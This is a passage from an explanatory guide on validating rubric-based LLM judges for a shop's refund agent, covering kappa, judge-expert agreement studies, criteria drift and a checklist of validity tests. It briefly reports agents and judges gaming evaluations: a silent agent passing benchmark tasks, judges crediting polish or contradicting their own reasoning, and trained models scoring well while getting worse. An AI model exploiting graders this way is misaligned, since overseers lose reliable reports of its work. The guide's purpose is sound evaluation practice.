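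If the shop's agent meets all eight criteria in 200 test conversations, the shop could claim that the agent handles late refund requests correctly, that it is ready to issue refunds unsupervised, or that it is good at customer service. The first claim mainly requires *content validity*, meaning that the cases and criteria cover the task. The second also requires *predictive validity*, meaning that scores predict how well the agent performs in use. The third is about a general ability that nobody can observe directly, so it would need evidence from many other kinds of conversation. The shop should write down its claim before it decides which checks to run.

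### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two staff members grade 100 conversations on whether the customer learned why the shop declined the refund. If both pass nearly every conversation, they will usually agree, even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
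| **First grader: not met** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 85 conversations. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "met" in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent of conversations and both say "not met" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 percent, so they would agree 65 percent of the time by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

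A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every answer passes. In *Autorubric*, which describes a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade chemistry students' answers that people had already graded. On one criterion, the judge matched the human verdict 93.1 percent of the time, but kappa was 0. Nearly every answer met the criterion, so a judge that passed everything would have done equally well. The shop faces the same problem with its forbidden actions. If 2 percent of conversations contain an improper promise, a judge that never notices one is right 98 percent of the time. Kappa would reveal this, but the shop should also add some conversations that contain such promises so that it has enough failures to test the judge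 on.

On another criterion, which gave credit for a partial explanation, kappa was −0.385 because the judge often gave credit that the human graders had withheld. The rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, and the judge received each criterion separately. The human graders may have treated the two as alternatives, while the judge reasonably counted a full explanation as a partial one too. If so, rewording the criterion would help more than changing the judge.

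### How close judges come to experts

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,100 finance and law tasks, for which 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria. To choose a judge, they had two experts and several models mark whether GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the tasks met each criterion. They then averaged each model's agreement with the two experts.

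| Grader compared with experts | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two best judges agreed with an expert about as closely as a second expert did. They scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, another measure of agreement. But the experts disagreed with each other quite often. If answers met about half the criteria, their kappa of 0.589 would mean they gave different verdicts on roughly one criterion in five, or three or four per task. A judge that matches the experts' level of agreement is therefore still applying some criteria that two qualified people interpret differently.

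Experts who hadn't written the tasks also reviewed the criteria and found 93.9 percent of them justified, disputing about one per task. This is good evidence that most of the criteria belong in the rubrics, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are complete, because the reviewers marked only whether they agreed with each listed criterion. Staff are more likely to find missing criteria by comparing whole conversations without a rubric.

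Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether graders agree most about the most important criteria, using two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but no experts. The judges graded three AI research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria that researchers had weighted by importance.

| Weight of criterion | Kappa between the two judges |
|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 0.566 |
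| 3 (core finding) | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on minor criteria, but they agreed no better on core findings than on supporting points. For the strongest of the three systems, kappa on core findings was only 0.314. In three-quarters of all disagreements, Gemini gave credit and Claude didn't, so a larger sample wouldn't remove the difference. The study can't show which judge was right.

Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 questions. Two judges who ranked at random, without ties, would agree on about 11.

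### Reliable rankings, less reliable verdicts

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found a similar contrast in a much larger study, *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded answers from 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges graded at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 gradings. Their rankings of the models by average score had a correlation of 0.99. For single answers, the correlation between their scores was 0.72, and a stricter measure of agreement, which is also lowered when one judge consistently scores higher than another, was 0.67.

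Averaging explains much of this apparent paradox, because most of the judges' independent errors cancel out over 100 tasks. The models were also easy to rank correctly, since their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. But training rewards single answers, and a judge that ranks models well may still be too noisy to identify which of an agent's attempts was better.

Song and colleagues suspect that judges agree partly because they all reward the same surface features, such as neat formatting and a confident tone. To test this, they compared the benchmark's usual criteria with rubrics grounded in domain knowledge. Each judge first listed relevant domain knowledge and biases that might affect its grading, then wrote a rubric and graded with it. For a Gothic horror story, criteria such as "psychological ambiguity" replaced "suspense" and "grammar". The usual criteria were broad but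 were already chosen for each task, so this was not a clean comparison of generic and specific criteria.

The researchers tried the grounded rubrics on answers from only two of the models. Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other, which they take as evidence that much of the earlier agreement was superficial. But much of the fall seems to be because the judges were now using different rubrics, which would reduce agreement anyway. In a further comparison, agreement was only 0.22 and 0.25 when the judges wrote their rubrics independently, and rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when they wrote their own criteria under five shared headings, such as content and style.

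The study also reports that grounded rubrics raised agreement by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, and lowered it by 0.06 in literature. These figures deserve little weight because they are hard to reconcile with such a large overall fall. The differences between fields are still plausible, since teachers and academics share more written standards than novelists do.

Lower agreement between judges can be an improvement when it happens because some of them have found real faults. In one example, a model wrote a pitch for a Chinese tutoring company whose business the government had banned in 2021. Under the usual criteria, Claude gave it 9.3 and Gemini gave it 9.9. With grounded rubrics, Claude identified the legal problem and some inconsistent figures and lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. But this is a single chosen case, and without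 human grades the study can't show which kind of rubric is more accurate in general.

### Clearer wording can miss what people meant

If judges disagree because a criterion is vague, clearer wording should help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October on three sets of texts that people had already graded: news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chat dialogues. Five judge models graded a fifth of the material, and the researchers identified the parts of each rubric the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those parts after seeing the cases on which the judges disagreed and the reasons they gave. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way. The researchers set their hypotheses and thresholds in advance and used the human grades only to evaluate the results.

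On the news summaries, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with the experts.

| Rubric for news summaries | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed parts rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The first column is Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to more than two graders and to ordered scales. The second is a rank correlation. Agreement among judges rose by much more than chance would explain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in agreement with experts runs from −0.037 to 0.021, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

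No effect met the researchers' thresholds on the other two datasets. On HealthBench, the rewriting changed only 5 of 34 criteria and affected 15 percent of the test items, so even a useful improvement would have been hard to detect. In all three datasets, rewriting the disputed parts led to slightly lower agreement with people than rewriting other parts, but each of these differences could be due to chance.

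The likely explanation is that a vague criterion has several possible readings, and the model that rewrites it has no information about which one people intended. Suppose the shop's rubric requires the agent to "explain the decision". If the rewritten version requires only a mention of the policy, the judges will agree with each other, but staff will still object. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judges to find vague criteria, and a few human grades or the original grading instructions to settle what those criteria mean. The advice is sensible, but they haven't tested it.

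### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may not know exactly what they want until they start grading. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading also leads them to revise the criteria. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in 2024. Some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen, so nobody can write a complete list beforehand.

For example, an employee at the shop starts grading with the rule that the agent must not promise a refund. In the thirtieth conversation, the agent writes "I'll see what I can do for you", and she decides that this breaks the rule because a customer will take it as a promise. Her new rule is better, but she has already passed two similar messages. Unless she grades them again, her verdicts follow two standards, and any kappa calculated from them will be hard to interpret.

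Fixing the criteria before anyone has seen an agent at work is therefore risky, but a developer who revises them after seeing the results may favour one agent without meaning to. A reasonable compromise is to revise the criteria on a practice set, then freeze them before grading the conversations that will decide which agent to use. The practice set should include conversations from several agents, since graders can react only to faults they have seen. If a later agent behaves in a new way, the shop can write a new version of the criteria and regrade the older agents with it.

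Graders can also change their standards because they are tired or have got used to a fault. The shop can check for this by mixing some early conversations into a later batch without marking them as repeats. If a verdict changes and the grader can state the new rule, the shop should consider adopting it; otherwise the change is probably noise.

### A sequence of checks

The shop can make the first four checks in the table with a handful of conversations, before it trains or compares any agents. The other checks take longer.

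| Check | What it can reveal | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent that does nothing | Credit for silence or a crash | Published: a silent agent passed 38 percent of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks |
| Grade a known good solution | An impossible task or a broken grader | Mostly recommended: it should expose faults like OSWorld's missing battery data |
| Grade a plausible wrong one | Credit for polish, or a misread criterion | Published: tests with altered or deliberately bad answers |
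| Grade a valid but unusual one | A criterion that demands one route or phrase | Audits found such faults later: using the check beforehand is a recommendation |
| Score the agent on held-out criteria | Gains limited to what training rewarded | Published: they exposed the fall in appropriateness in the ProRubric experiment |
| Repeat expert review after optimisation | Faults that training introduced or left | Published: the co-scientist study |
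| Compare scores with field outcomes | A score that doesn't predict results | Recommended only |

For the customer at day 35, staff can write the good solution themselves. The plausible wrong solution might be a warm, well-organised refusal that never mentions the time limit and leaves a false claim in the notes. The unusual solution should differ in a way the criteria allow, for instance by writing "two weeks". If that conversation fails, the criteria are testing style or habit.

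Testing judges on a deliberately bad answer can reveal an error that comparing their verdicts with each other would miss. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested each judge on answers they had written to be clearly good or clearly bad. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response that consisted entirely of such questions. It correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna, a judge from a different company, also returned "met" on its lowest reasoning setting.

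Three of the shop's eight criteria also describe something the agent must not do, so judges could make the same mistake with them. Akyürek and colleagues write every criterion to check whether something good or bad is present, and give the bad ones negative weights. The shop could ask its judge whether the agent promised a refund, and fail the conversation if it did. It should also test the judge on subtler mistakes, since Fan and Yoon found that a judge often gave credit even after they removed the content that earned it.

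Held-out criteria are useful only while they don't influence the agent. If the shop trains ten versions of its agent and picks the one that does best on the held-out criteria, it has started optimising for those criteria too. Rao and Callison-Burch ran into a related problem with held-out prompts. They trained a small model on rubric rewards and chose the one of ten saved versions that scored best on 81 prompts kept out of training. On the same prompts, its score was 0.039 higher than the original model's. When both models wrote new answers and a different judge graded them, the difference was 0.023, which could easily be chance. They acknowledge that they had no separate test set.

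Experts should review the agent's work again after training, because a judge that agreed with staff about the old agent's work may disagree with them about the new agent's. This happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge. Staff should grade a random sample of new conversations plus some of the highest-scoring ones, where undeserved credit is most likely. In the co-scientist study, it took experts to notice that the trained model's plans had become less feasible.

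*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for choosing a judge. The shop would decide what to measure, look for missing or constant scores, and compare cheap local judges with commercial ones. It would then test whether a judge favours models from its own family and whether changing the judge changes which agent it would choose. Only judges that pass these stages are compared with experts, which saves the experts' time.

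The researchers tried the first five stages on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found answers that had been cut off and a commercial judge that reported hallucinations no other judge found. But the data were synthetic and no expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows whether the remaining judges are accurate. Under their proposed rule for the last stage, a judge passes if its agreement with experts is statistically indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. That is too easy with a small sample, because with only twenty conversations the uncertainty would be so large that even a poor judge might pass. The shop should decide in advance how large a gap between the two levels of agreement it can accept, and grade enough conversations to rule out a larger one.

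There is less evidence on whether rubric scores predict how agents perform in use. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts that called for controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users. It lists predictive validity among the open research problems and gives no data on it. PRBench and Autorubric compare their judges with other graders and reference labels, but not with what happened after someone used an answer.

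A large shop could collect this evidence itself by assigning refund requests at random to two agents with different scores and having staff check how often each agent wrongly paid or refused. Without random assignment, one agent might get easier customers. Counting complaints would be simpler but misleading, since correct refusals also cause complaints. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2 percent and 1 percent, the shop would need about 2,300 requests per agent. A shop that receives 20,000 requests a year would need about three months to collect that many, while one that receives 200 would need more than twenty years.

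If the higher-scoring agent makes as many mistakes with real customers as the lower-scoring one, the shop can use its criteria to grade the conversations where the agent made mistakes. If those conversations pass, either the criteria are incomplete or the judge is misapplying them. If they fail, the criteria work, and the test cases probably didn't include enough of the situations customers bring.
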